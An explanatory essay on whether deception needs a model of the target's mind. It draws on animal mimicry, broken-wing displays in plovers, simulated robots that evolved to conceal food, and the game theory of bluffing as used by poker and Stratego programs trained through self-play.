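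Some orchids lure male wasps or bees with flowers that look and smell like females, and the males pollinate the flowers while trying to mate. An orchid has no nervous system with which to represent anything, yet its scent can match the male's preferences closely. A lure can even match a preference that no person knew about. *A male-derived volatile sex pheromone in Caenorhabditis nematodes identified through its mimicry by a predator* (2026) describes a sex pheromone in nematode worms that researchers identified through a predator's imitation of it.

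It is also uncertain how much goes on in the target's mind. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception* raises the question of whether a male moth following a spider's scent trail perceives a female at the end of it or just responds to a chemical, and proposes testing whether he expects to find a whole female there. The spider gets its meal in either case, but the answer matters for definitions of deception that require the target to represent something false.

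### Signals stronger than the real thing

So far, the deceiver has copied something. A signal can also work by exaggeration, as the biologist Niko Tinbergen discovered with gulls.

Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on their parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. When Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with spots of different colours, they pecked more at a black spot than a red one, although people often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed this result to showing them the red-spotted head more often than the others, and adjusted the figures without repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) tested chicks with both unequal and equal presentation. Chicks that saw the red-spotted head more often lost interest in it, but those that saw all the heads equally often pecked most at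 the red spot.

Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip got even more pecks than a realistic head. The rod is a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Eggs can also be supernormal stimuli. In *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, Davies (1999) reports that herring gulls preferred a model egg slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, about the biologist who made some two hundred of these dummies, however, reports that the gulls hardly cared about dots or colour but would do all they could to retrieve a very large egg, as long as it had no sharp corners.

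Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, sets out two common explanations for preferences like a chick's for a thin red rod with white stripes over its parent. One is that they are by-products of how the nervous system works. Chicks in the wild never meet striped rods, so natural selection has had no chance to remove a liking for them. The other is that the response serves some other purpose. Ross-Smith found that chicks chose food that was red, thin or marked with white stripes, so the rod may have appealed to them because it resembled food they prefer. The experiments could not rule out the by-product explanation. Learning can have a similar effect. If an animal is rewarded for responding to one colour but not another, it may respond most strongly to a third colour that differs even more from the unrewarded one.

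In sensory exploitation, a signal triggers a response that the receiver already has for another purpose. For example, females of several fish species are drawn to red males, even where the males of their own species are not red. Foods rich in carotenoids, which fish need, are also red. The first male to turn red would therefore gain from a preference that had evolved for finding food.

### A chick that sounds like a brood

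A young common cuckoo throws its host's eggs and chicks out of the nest. It needs about as much food as a whole brood but has only one mouth. Reed warblers, one of its hosts, decide how much food to bring partly by how many open mouths they see and partly by how much begging they hear.

Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) investigated how a cuckoo chick gets reed warblers to bring it so much food. They first put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about as heavy as a young cuckoo, in a reed warbler's nest. The warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo, so size alone could not explain the cuckoo's success. They then placed a loudspeaker beside the chick and played a cuckoo's calls, and the warblers fed the chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. The calls of a brood of reed warblers had the same effect. One reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole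 brood about 3.6 times, while a cuckoo calls about 5.6 times. Davies concludes that the cuckoo makes up for having only one mouth by sounding like a nestful of chicks.

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo also grows up alone in its host's nest, and it uses a visual signal to make up for having only one mouth. The chick has a patch of bare skin on its wing, the same yellow as the inside of its mouth, which it displays when a foster parent arrives with food (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005, *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*). *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) reports that parents tried to put food on the patch. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports that the chicks got less food when the researchers painted the patches black. It adds that the patch doesn't look much like a mouth,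 but that the nest is fairly dark.

These begging signals work in different ways, though people sometimes call them all supernormal stimuli. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds*, distinguish parasites that use the signals the hosts' own chicks use to beg for food from parasites that exploit some other sensitivity of the hosts. The cuckoo's call is of the first kind. Its rapid calling is exaggerated compared with a single chick's, but close to what the parents hear from a real brood. The claim that cuckoos' brightly coloured mouths are supernormal has less support. *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* says that it fell out of favour for lack of experimental evidence, but criticises the earlier experiments for ignoring how birds see colour.

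Reed warblers keep feeding a cuckoo chick as it grows to six times their own weight. Arnon Lotem has suggested that they would do worse if they learned to recognise their own chicks. If a cuckoo were the only chick in a pair's first nest, they would learn that chicks look like cuckoos and then reject all their own young for the rest of their lives. Warblers that accept any chick in the nest lose some broods but avoid this mistake. The rule that the cuckoo exploits may therefore be the best one available to them.

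### When nothing has the function of misleading

In Western Australia, male jewel beetles try to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are brown and shiny like a female's wing cases but much bigger. The bottle is a supernormal stimulus, and it misleads the beetle as much as a *Photuris* misleads the male firefly that flies to it. But the bottle does not count as deceptive under functional definitions of deception, because fooling beetles is not why bottles are brown, and neither the brewer nor the bottle gains anything from the mistake.

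If a plant evolved a seed pod that looked like a female beetle and used the males to spread its pollen, a male might go through exactly the same internal steps as he does with the bottle. The difference would lie in the history that produced the pod.

### Where these deceptions fail

A deception that evolved to exploit one species' response to a cue may fail on another species. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether cuckoo calls also work on barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. Over three breeding seasons in north-eastern China, they played recordings beside swallow nests and counted the parents' feeding visits. Males fed their chicks less often during cuckoo calls than during silence or the calls of swallow chicks, although the researchers had expected cuckoo calls to increase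 the visits. Females also fed their chicks less often, but only when the calls came from cuckoos raised by reed warblers.

The comparison was imperfect because the cuckoo recordings played a few decibels more quietly than the swallow recordings, and only one of the cuckoos had grown up in a swallow's nest. Some such signals also work on a wider range of species. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the calls of shiny cowbird chicks, also parasites, made both a host species and a non-host, the great tit, bring more food. A signal can work on a species it did not evolve to deceive if that species responds to the same cue.

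An inherited deception can stop working if the target's response changes. Suppose male *Photinus* fireflies came to ignore any reply that arrived in less than seven seconds. A female *Photuris* with an inherited delay of 5.5 seconds would keep answering too early and catch nothing. Her species could recover only if some females happened to answer later and left more young. A person using a torch to imitate the reply, knowing why the males had stopped coming, could wait longer the same evening.

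Some begging signals, however, can change within days rather than over generations. Newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos call like the chicks of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how cuckoo chicks moved to a buff-rumped thornbill's nest change their calls over the following days until they closely resemble those of thornbill chicks. Davies had raised the possibility that foster parents shape a cuckoo's calls by feeding it more when it makes some sounds than others. A chick that learned this way could adapt to a new host and would need only to repeat whatever had brought food.

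## Whose reasons are they when no one has the deception in mind?

Some ground-nesting birds protect their young with what looks like acting. When a fox or a person comes near, the parent slips away from the nest and flutters along the ground, calling loudly and dragging a wing as if it were broken. The predator goes after what seems an easy meal, and once it is far enough from the nest, the bird flies off. Biologists have recorded this broken-wing display in 285 species from 52 families. Carstens reports in *The Scientist* that birds typically perform it for predators that hunt on the ground by day.

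In the 1983 article *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, Daniel Dennett wrote out the reasoning that would lead a clever parent bird to fake a broken wing. The predator will soon find the chicks unless something distracts it. It would chase the parent instead, but only if it thought it had a chance of a catch. Evidence that the parent could not fly would make it think so, so the parent should pretend to have a broken wing. A bird that reasoned this way would be attributing a desire and a belief to the predator and planning to give it a false belief. Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird does so. He suggested that the bird sees a predator and feels a sudden urge to do "that silly broken-wing dance".

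The reasoning nevertheless explains why the display exists. Parents that drew predators away by looking injured lost fewer chicks. Dennett calls this a free-floating rationale, a reason that explains why a trait exists although no one has ever represented that reason. Such a rationale also supports predictions. For example, moths should not have eyespots on their wings in places where only bats hunt them, because bats can hardly see eyespots and would not be fooled by them.

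Honest behaviour can have a free-floating rationale too. Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* (1996) describes how a hare stands on its hind legs and stares at a fox that is too far away to catch it. The fox usually gives up, which saves both animals a chase, though the hare has probably never worked this out. Dennett later summed up such cases as "competence without comprehension", a phrase that The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* illustrates with computers, which calculate without understanding arithmetic.

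Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett’s Free-Floating Rationales*, accepts Dennett's account of the bird but objects to the term "free-floating rationale". He argues that the rationale is an idea in the observer's mind, which corresponds to a pattern in the world, and that calling it "free-floating" turns it into a thing. Dennett's answer, in a 2014 essay that Benzon quotes, is that asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists to think of them. Dennett also writes of "Mother Nature" choosing designs for reasons. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances*, objects that crediting Mother Nature with beliefs adds nothing to the explanation. Neither objection implies that the bird does the reasoning. If von Bülow is right, nothing even resembling a belief about predators helped produce the display.

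### What plovers adjust to

The biologist Carolyn Ristau began to study the display after hearing Dennett remark at a workshop that these birds were only performing innate responses. Many biologists then thought that the display was a kind of convulsion, which came from a conflict between the urge to flee and the urge to attack and sent the bird off in a random direction. In experiments that she published in 1991, Ristau had a person walk about near the eggs or chicks of piping plovers, small shorebirds that nest on sandy beaches. The intruder sometimes followed a displaying bird and sometimes did not. (Ristau also tried a remote-controlled stuffed raccoon, but it could not cope with the beach.)

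In 44 of 45 cases, an intruder who had followed the displaying bird to the end would have finished farther from the nest or young. The birds often moved to a new position before displaying. When they flew there, they landed closer to the intruder all 13 times and closer to the centre of the intruder's field of view 11 times, which an urge to flee does not easily explain. They also looked back over their shoulders as they fluttered. When the intruder did not follow, the bird broke off and went back towards the intruder in 17 of 31 cases, and in nine others it carried on or displayed more intensely. The bird did not go back in any of the five cases where the intruder followed.

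Ristau concludes that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. That would make it a first-order intentional system on Dennett's scale, because it has a desire about where the intruder goes but no thought about what the intruder believes. Veit (2025), in *Pathological complexity and the function of consciousness in nature*, likewise concludes from the experiments that plovers use the display strategically rather than by reflex. But the results may not require even a desire, since a bird could do all this by moving into the intruder's view, fluttering away from the nest and going back whenever the intruder stopped following. Stieg (2011), in *The Intentionality of Plover Cognitive States*, replies that anyone who treats mental states as tools for predicting behaviour should attribute them to plovers as readily as to people who behave similarly. Stieg argues that those who think mental states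 are real also have grounds to attribute them to plovers, because the birds' behaviour is so complex and flexible.

Two other experiments tested what the birds notice about people. In one, two people in different clothes walked past a nest at a distance, and then one of them went up and stood over it. After about two such visits, the plovers became more agitated when this person passed at a distance than when the other person did. In the second experiment, one person looked towards the dunes where the nest was and the other looked out to sea. The plovers stayed off their nests longer after the person looked towards the dunes. Ristau suggests that this may be a step towards taking another's perspective, but points out that the birds could have used the direction of the person's head or body. The plovers in the first experiment could also have learned to fear the person who stood over their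 eggs without thinking that this person knew where the eggs were.

Ristau herself is puzzled that a bird returning to an intruder who has not followed it walks normally or flies, in plain view of the person it is supposed to be convincing that it cannot fly. A bird tracking the intruder's beliefs should avoid this. An experiment could compare how plovers display to intruders who have just seen them fly and to intruders who have not. If they displayed equally to both, they would be tracking the intruder's movements rather than the intruder's beliefs.

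### What selection stores about the target

Such a display may, however, depend on a model of the predator. Over many generations, predators have in effect tested its variants, so the surviving display fits what they notice and chase. It therefore carries information about them. Suppose that the predators in a region follow only one of eight kinds of flutter, and that a visiting biologist has no idea which. If only birds with the right flutter have survived, the biologist can find out by watching a single bird, which provides log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information about the predators. Someone who thinks that deception requires a model could say that the bird has one in its genes.

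John Krebs and Richard Dawkins gave an influential account of how traits come to fit their targets in this way. They use "mind-reading" for something less than theory of mind. College of the Holy Cross' *Class Notes* explain that the term means guessing what another animal will do next. A dog must bare its teeth before it bites, for instance, so another dog may escape a bite by retreating when it sees bared teeth. But if dogs retreat from bared teeth, a dog can drive others away by baring its teeth with no intention of biting.

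In this example the target is the one reading minds. Krebs and Dawkins (1984) write in *Animal signals* that mind-reading is "not a necessary prerequisite for the evolution of manipulation", though probably a common one. They argue that animals are usually open to manipulation because their senses are tuned to signs of what others will do, which a manipulator can exploit. A fox that takes a dragging wing as a sign that a bird can't escape is vulnerable to the plover's display in this way. A fox that ignored such signs would be harder to lure, but it would also miss birds that really were injured.

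Targets can evolve too. Hurd's encyclopedia entry on honest signals describes the arms race that Dawkins and Krebs expected, in which signallers evolve ever more hypnotic signals and targets evolve greater "sales resistance". Noble tested this idea with simulations in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, and signalling evolved only where both parties benefited. Deception is still possible, because responding to a signal can benefit the target on average even if some senders exploit the response, as hoverflies exploit birds' avoidance of wasps.

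Whether the information stored in a display amounts to a model depends on what the animal can do with it. Krebs and Dawkins's comparison with a key is helpful. A key's shape carries information about the lock it fits, and a locksmith could use it to work out how the lock is made. Someone who only has the key can open the door with it, but can't use it to find out whether a hairpin would also work, or what to do when the lock has changed. Similarly, the plover's display reflects the fact that predators chase injured birds, but nothing suggests that the bird can use this fact for anything else. A person who knew it could invent a new trick, such as tying a lame hen to a stake to draw foxes away from a farmyard. They could also work out that a fox that had learned to search where a display began would need to be handled differently.

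Calling the stored information a model would make the claim that deception requires a model almost trivial. Any well-adapted trait carries information about what it is adapted to, as a fish's shape does about water, so a stick insect would have a model of the bird that fails to notice it. It is more useful to reserve "model" for something the deceiver itself can consult when circumstances change.

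The plover does take in new information about where the intruder is and whether it is following. Dennett calls such animals "unthinking natural psychologists", which have a long list of cues linked to a long list of responses and consult no model of another's mind. Plovers have several responses, such as sitting far from the nest as if on eggs, or running along wiggling their rumps like a rodent. Their close relatives the killdeer rarely use the broken-wing display on a grazing cow, which might tread on the eggs but does not eat birds. They may lunge at its face instead. Andrew Whiten argues that one representation is more economical than many separate rules, which suggests that such lists can't grow forever. But Dennett points out that nobody knows how long a list a nervous system can hold, and that a few hundred thousand such links might work together efficiently in a brain.

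### Does a history of selection favour one reason over another?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection can give a trait one particular reason. Polar bears are white and live among snow, so being white and matching the background have always gone together. A breeder has aims, and could choose bears for their whiteness without caring whether they matched anything. Natural selection has no aims, so Fodor concluded that there is no fact about which of the two properties it favoured. His argument also applies to the plover, whose display makes predators treat the bird as injured and move away from the nest. If these two effects have always occurred together, it is unclear what would make misleading the predator the reason for the display. Functional definitions of deception would face the same problem, since they require a trait to have the function of misleading.

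Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who both explain a trait's function by the effects for which its ancestors were selected, reply that two properties can always occur together and still differ in what they cause. Whiteness helped bears only because it matched the snow, and on dark rock it would have made them conspicuous. Similarly, the display presumably drew predators because it made the bird look easy to catch, and equally vigorous flapping by an obviously healthy bird would have drawn fewer.

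Sometimes the different descriptions are compatible. In an example of Neander's, a change in the blood of some antelope lets them take up more oxygen and so survive on higher ground. Selection favoured the change for both effects, because the first led to the second. Misleading the predator and getting it to move are likewise two steps in one process.

This reply is convincing, but it does not settle exactly what the target gets wrong. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. When it snaps at a pellet, Millikan would say it has mistaken the pellet for food, whereas on Neander's view it has correctly detected something small, dark and moving. As with the moth that follows a spider's scent, it is unclear whether a fox that follows a plover has a false belief or just responds to fluttering.

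### Robots that stopped giving away their food

Researchers who study wild animals have to reconstruct a trait's history from its present form. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, had a complete record because they simulated the whole history. Their simulated robots moved around a square arena, three metres across, with a food source and a poison source near opposite corners. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also emit blue light, which the other robots could see. The set-up came from an earlier experiment, which Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) describe in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence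 of Communication in Robots*.

A small neural network controlled each robot. It had 11 inputs from the robot's camera and floor sensors, and three outputs, two for the speeds of its tracks and one for the blue light. Each robot inherited the strengths of the network's 33 connections, which were random in the first generation. The 1,000 robots were divided into 100 groups of ten. The best-scoring fifth of each generation became the parents of the next, with some mutation and mixing of their genes. Mitri and colleagues ran this for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times.

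The researchers first made the robots flash a blue light at random, with the light on half the time. As robots became better at finding food and staying there, more blue light came from near the food. After the ninth generation, robots tended to drive towards blue light. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food and robots sometimes pushed one another away.

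In the main experiment, the use of the light could evolve too. Mitri and colleagues measured how well it gave away the food by dividing each robot's view into four quarters and ranking them by brightness. If *p₁* to *p₄* are the shares of the time for which the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, the information is

I = (H_max − H) / H_max, where H = −Σ p log p

and H_max is the value of H when all four shares are equal. The result is 0 if the light is no guide to the food and 1 if it is a perfect one. It peaked at about 0.12 in the sixteenth generation, which is what one would get if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent. Then it fell sharply. After 52 generations, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

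The robots as a group never hid the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up beside the food, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that concealment weakened the selection that had produced it. Once blue light was a poor guide to where the food was, robots were less attracted to it, so a robot that lit up while feeding drew fewer rivals and lost less by doing so.

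The experiment also shows how to find out which effect selection has favoured. Robots did not go dark to save energy, because emitting light carried no penalty. Selection for darkness near the food tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, as one would expect if darkness was favoured because it kept rivals away. However, the correlation was weak and was significant in only 11 of the 20 runs.

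This is an early result with very simple robots and equally simple targets, and the robots withheld information rather than sending a false signal. Still, concealment evolved even though no robot had a model of its target and no programmer had put one there, since the light was not part of the scoring. The inherited connections also could not adjust to different rivals. Among robots that always drove away from blue light, one of these robots could have kept the food to itself by lighting up, but it would have gone on feeding with its light off while its rivals crowded in.

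## Can bluffing pay without a picture of the opponent's mind?

A fixed habit like the robots' staying dark works only while rivals keep responding in the same way. Poker players face opponents who notice habits and change their play. Even so, a bettor who knows nothing about how an opponent thinks can profit from bluffing, even if that opponent knows exactly how often the bettor bluffs.

### A game with one bet

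Two players compete for a pot of 1 unit. The bettor is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand and knows which it is, but the caller doesn't. The bettor may bet 1 unit or check, which means not betting. After a check, the players show their hands and the winner takes the pot. After a bet, the caller may fold and give up the pot, or call by also putting in 1 unit, and then the winner takes everything.

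If the bettor bet only on winning hands, a caller who knew this would always fold. The bettor would win 1 unit half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5. If the bettor bet on every hand, the caller would always call. The bettor would win 2 units with a winning hand (the pot and the caller's unit) and lose 1 with a losing hand, again averaging 0.5.

It is better to bluff some of the time. Let *x* be the share of bets that are bluffs, P the size of the pot and B the size of the bet. A caller wins P + B by calling a bluff and loses B by calling a winning hand, so calling brings on average

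x(P + B) − (1 − x)B

This is zero when x = B / (P + 2B), which is 1/3 here. The bettor reaches that share by betting with every winning hand and half of the losing ones. The caller then does equally well by calling or folding.

The caller's best rate follows in the same way. A bluff wins P if the caller folds and loses B if the caller calls. If *c* is the share of bets the caller calls, a bluff brings on average

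(1 − c)P − cB

The expected profit from a bluff is zero when c = P / (P + B), or 1/2. Bluffing would make money on average if the caller called less often than this, and lose money if the caller called more often.

These two rates form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A winning hand now earns the bettor 1 unit when the caller folds and 2 when the caller calls, an average of 1.5. A losing hand earns an average of 0, whether the bettor bluffs or checks. Overall, the bettor earns 0.75 a hand, compared with 0.5 for a bettor who is known never to bluff. The extra 0.25 comes entirely from the winning hands, because a caller who can't rule out a bluff calls half the time.

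The bettor also earns 0.75 on average whatever the caller does. If the caller always folds, the bettor wins the pot with every winning hand and half of the losing ones, which gives 0.5 + 0.25. If the caller always calls, the bettor averages 1 from winning hands and loses 0.25 on bluffs. The bettor can therefore toss a coin whenever a losing hand comes up, and bluff on heads. This behaviour rule depends only on the bettor's own cards and the coin, so it works equally well whether the caller is shrewd or not paying attention.

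### Learning to bluff by self-play

Real poker has too many situations for anyone to work out the rates by hand. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain how programs find them using counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against copies of itself, at first choosing actions at random. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse each other available action would have done. It adds the difference to a running total called that action's regret, and from then on chooses actions with higher totals more often.

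In the one-bet game, a bettor playing at random bets on half of its hands of each kind, so half of its bets are bluffs. Calling such a bet gains 0.5 on average, so the copy in the caller's seat begins to call more. Once it calls more than half the time, bluffs lose money and the bettor's regrets lead it to check its losing hands more often. When bluffs fall below a third of bets, calling loses money, the caller folds more, and bluffing becomes profitable again. Play swings back and forth, but the average over all the rounds approaches the equilibrium, without using any record of human play. Mathematicians have proved that the average does this in every two-player zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

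*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts how two programs, DeepStack and Libratus, beat some of the strongest human players at two-player poker. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, extended this to six-player games. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus beat 13 professionals, playing five at a time, over 10,000 hands. Each of them had won more than $1 million at poker. Two more professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on a single server and cost about $144 at the rental prices of the time.

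Pluribus did not adjust to its opponents' habits. In Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, Brown says that it wins even when professionals have time to observe its strategy and adapt. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, and Pluribus's method may not find an equilibrium, so the evidence that it plays well is its record of wins.

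Later programs have beaten top players at games that hide far more information. In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent can't see. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned by self-play and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him and spread the games over three weeks, which gave him time to look for weaknesses. A version of Ataraxos also beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a shorter game that calls for more bluffing. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned an online strategy game only from whether it won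 or lost. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

### Threats from a soft shell

Natural selection can also produce bluffing. Mantis shrimps are crustaceans that live in cavities in shallow tropical waters and fight over them with club-like limbs. Each time they shed their shells, they spend four to ten days too soft to hurt a hard-shelled rival.

In 1983 Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell published an experiment on how newly moulted mantis shrimp defend their homes, summarised by Mykietiak (2010) in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*. The researchers let a mantis shrimp settle in a cavity in a small arena and then put in a hard-shelled intruder. Newly moulted residents threatened the intruder by leaning out and spreading their striking limbs in 15 of 17 trials. Hard-shelled residents did so in only 4 of 19, because they tended to attack instead. The newly moulted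 residents always fled if they failed to deter the intruder.

Mykietiak takes their flight as further proof that they were trying to bluff. But an animal that can't fight has good reason to flee, whatever its display was for. A simple rule would also produce the whole sequence: when soft, display at an intruder, and leave if it keeps coming. The rule depends on the state of the animal's own body and its rival's movements.

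According to the University of Rochester, Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons showed with a mathematical model that threats can keep working even though some are bluffs. Biologists had thought that such bluffing could not last, because rivals would learn to ignore threats. Adams had watched hundreds of these contests in Panama, and in the species he studied, both the strongest and the weakest animals threaten. He compares this to draw poker, in which raising the stakes with a weak hand is sometimes the best strategy.

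The break-even share of bluffs is L / (G + L), as for birds and mimics, where G is now what an intruder gains by ignoring a bluff and L is what it loses by ignoring a real threat. In the one-bet poker game, G is 2 and L is 1, which gives 1/3 again. The share of bluffs among mantis shrimps depends on how many are soft at any one time. If residents threaten as often in the wild as they did in the experiment, about 18 per cent of threats would be bluffs if one in twenty were soft, and about 32 per cent if one in ten were. A hard-shelled mantis shrimp can do a rival serious damage, so L may well be large enough that intruders do best to heed threats at either rate.

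Biologists call a stable mixture of honest and dishonest signals a hybrid equilibrium. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example in which males signal that they are high-quality. A female gains 2 by mating with a high-quality male, 0 by mating with a low-quality one and 1 by refusing. If half the males that signal are low-quality, she does equally well by accepting or refusing them. A low-quality male gains 2 if he mates and 1 if he doesn't, but signalling reduces his gain. If the reduction is 0.4, he does equally well by bluffing or not signalling when females accept 40 per cent of the males that signal.

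Evolution can reach such a mixture without any reasoning. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a game in which needy or healthy offspring beg from a parent. Healthy offspring gain by begging when parents respond to it, but if too many do so, parents gain by ignoring begging. The populations can circle around the equilibrium, much as the poker program's strategies swing during self-play. Across 1,000 random versions of the game, each run from 1,000 starting points, partly honest begging was considerably more likely to evolve than fully honest begging was in a matching set of games.

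Whether bluffing in threat displays evolves this way is more disputed, because some simulations of animal contests produced no signalling at all. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, found that the outcome depended mainly on the assumed costs and benefits and on the strategies present at the start. Honest signalling and mixtures of honesty and bluffing both evolved more easily from a few strategies than from a random assortment. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024) presents a model in which exaggerated signals persist even though contestants can test each other's real strength in a scuffle before they decide to fight.

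### Talk that costs nothing

A bluff in poker costs money when the opponent calls it, but words are often free. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such "cheap talk" can still carry information when the speaker's and listener's interests differ, as long as they don't differ too much.

Suppose a department head knows how much money a project needs, while the finance director knows only that any amount up to £1 million is equally likely. The director wants to provide exactly what the project needs, but the head wants £100,000 more. If the director believed exact figures, the head would add £100,000, so the director can't trust them. But the head can credibly say whether the project needs more or less than £300,000. The director responds to "less" with £150,000 and to "more" with £650,000, the averages of the two ranges. A head whose project needs exactly £300,000 wants £400,000,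 which is halfway between those sums, and so doesn't mind which the director provides. Heads who need less prefer the smaller sum and heads who need more prefer the larger one, so none of them gains by lying.

The director can still lose in a particular case. If the project needs £310,000, the head truthfully says "more" and gets £650,000, though the director would have come closer to the right amount by hearing "less". There is also always another equilibrium in which the head's words carry no information and the director ignores them.

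In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2020) uses games like this to distinguish lying from deception. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. Lying requires no model of how the audience will respond. If sellers always exaggerate and buyers always allow for it, the sellers lie but deceive nobody. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

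Sobel makes "further from the truth" precise. Beliefs after message *m* are further from the truth than beliefs after message *n* if they are a mixture of the beliefs after *n* and beliefs that rule the truth out altogether. In the one-bet game, a caller who sees a check knows that the hand is a losing one. After a bluff, the caller gives this only a 1/3 chance. The caller's beliefs are then

1/3 × (certainly losing) + 2/3 × (certainly winning)

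The first part is what the caller would have believed after a check, and the second part rules out the truth. The bluff is therefore deceptive, even though the bettor made no statement and so told no lie.

### When the target knows the odds

It may seem odd to call the bluff deceptive when the caller knows that one bet in three is a bluff. The caller's belief is correct over many hands, as a forecaster can be right to give a 30 per cent chance of rain on days when it rains. Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, economists whom Sobel discusses, would not call it deception, because they hold that deception requires beliefs that don't match what the sender actually does, and in equilibrium nobody has such beliefs. The traditional definition may exclude the bluff too, since a caller who thinks the bettor probably has a winning hand is right about the probability.

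But nobody is working against the forecaster. The bettor could have checked and shown the caller the truth, but chose a move that made the truth look less likely. When the caller folds, he gives up a pot he would have won. Knowing the bluffing rate doesn't protect him from this. He earns 0.25 a hand, compared with 0.5 against a bettor he knows never bluffs. He can be right about the bettor's strategy and still be wrong about a particular hand.

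*The Moral Poker Face* points out that poker players know bluffing is part of the game, whereas people in everyday life often don't know that anyone is bluffing. That difference affects whether a bluff is permissible, but a bluff can still mislead someone who has agreed to the risk of being bluffed.

Sobel writes that deception, unlike lying, requires a "theory of mind", because the sender must have a model of how the receiver interprets messages. By that definition, a bettor who tosses a coin and has never thought about the caller's beliefs deceives nobody. But the calculation above uses only the caller's beliefs, which an onlooker could work out just as well. The caller's beliefs, choices and losses are the same whether or not the bettor has a model of them. Sobel's requirement is therefore part of his definition of "deception", and a bluff can succeed without meeting it.

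### A thin model of the opponent

The bettor's strategy could still be said to contain a model of the opponent. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, describes equilibrium as traditional game theory's built-in model of strategic thinking, since each player's choice has to be the best response to the others'. The calculation of the bluffing rate used the caller's gains and losses, and assumed that the caller would prefer whichever option paid more. Self-play programs also represent their opponents' strategies, because they can't calculate what another action would have earned without knowing how the opponents would have responded. Ataraxos has a separate network that estimates the identities of hidden pieces. DeepStack took account of both players' probabilities for the hidden cards, which comes close to attributing beliefs to the opponent.

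The objection is right about how people and programs find these strategies. But such a model covers only cards, pieces, moves and payoffs, not what makes one opponent different from another. Ataraxos learned to estimate hidden pieces by playing against itself, so it had no information about how Niemeijer in particular liked to arrange his pieces.

The bettor also doesn't need a model of the caller once the rate is known. The 0.75 doesn't depend on the caller being rational, an assumption that explains only why the bettor can't count on earning more. Someone can memorise the rule about the coin and follow it without knowing why it works. Any model of the caller then belongs to whoever worked out the rule, as with the hunter who carves a decoy, although nobody worked out the rule that the mantis shrimp follows.

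Poker's rules, however, give a program a short list of moves and fix what each outcome is worth, so it can try everything millions of times. Someone who has to invent an excuse on the spot has no such list and no chance to practise. Success at poker therefore shows that bluffing can be flexible within a game without a detailed model of the opponent, but it is weak evidence about new deceptions outside games.

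### Playing safe and playing the opponent

A strategy that no opponent can exploit may fail to exploit a weak opponent. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper would beat that opponent, until the opponent switched to scissors.

In the one-bet game, a timid caller might call only 30 per cent of bets. A bettor who knew this could bluff with every losing hand and earn 0.85 on average instead of 0.75. Against a caller who calls 80 per cent of bets, the bettor should never bluff and would earn 0.9 on average. But if the timid caller started calling every bet, or the other caller started folding every time, the bettor's average would drop to 0.5.

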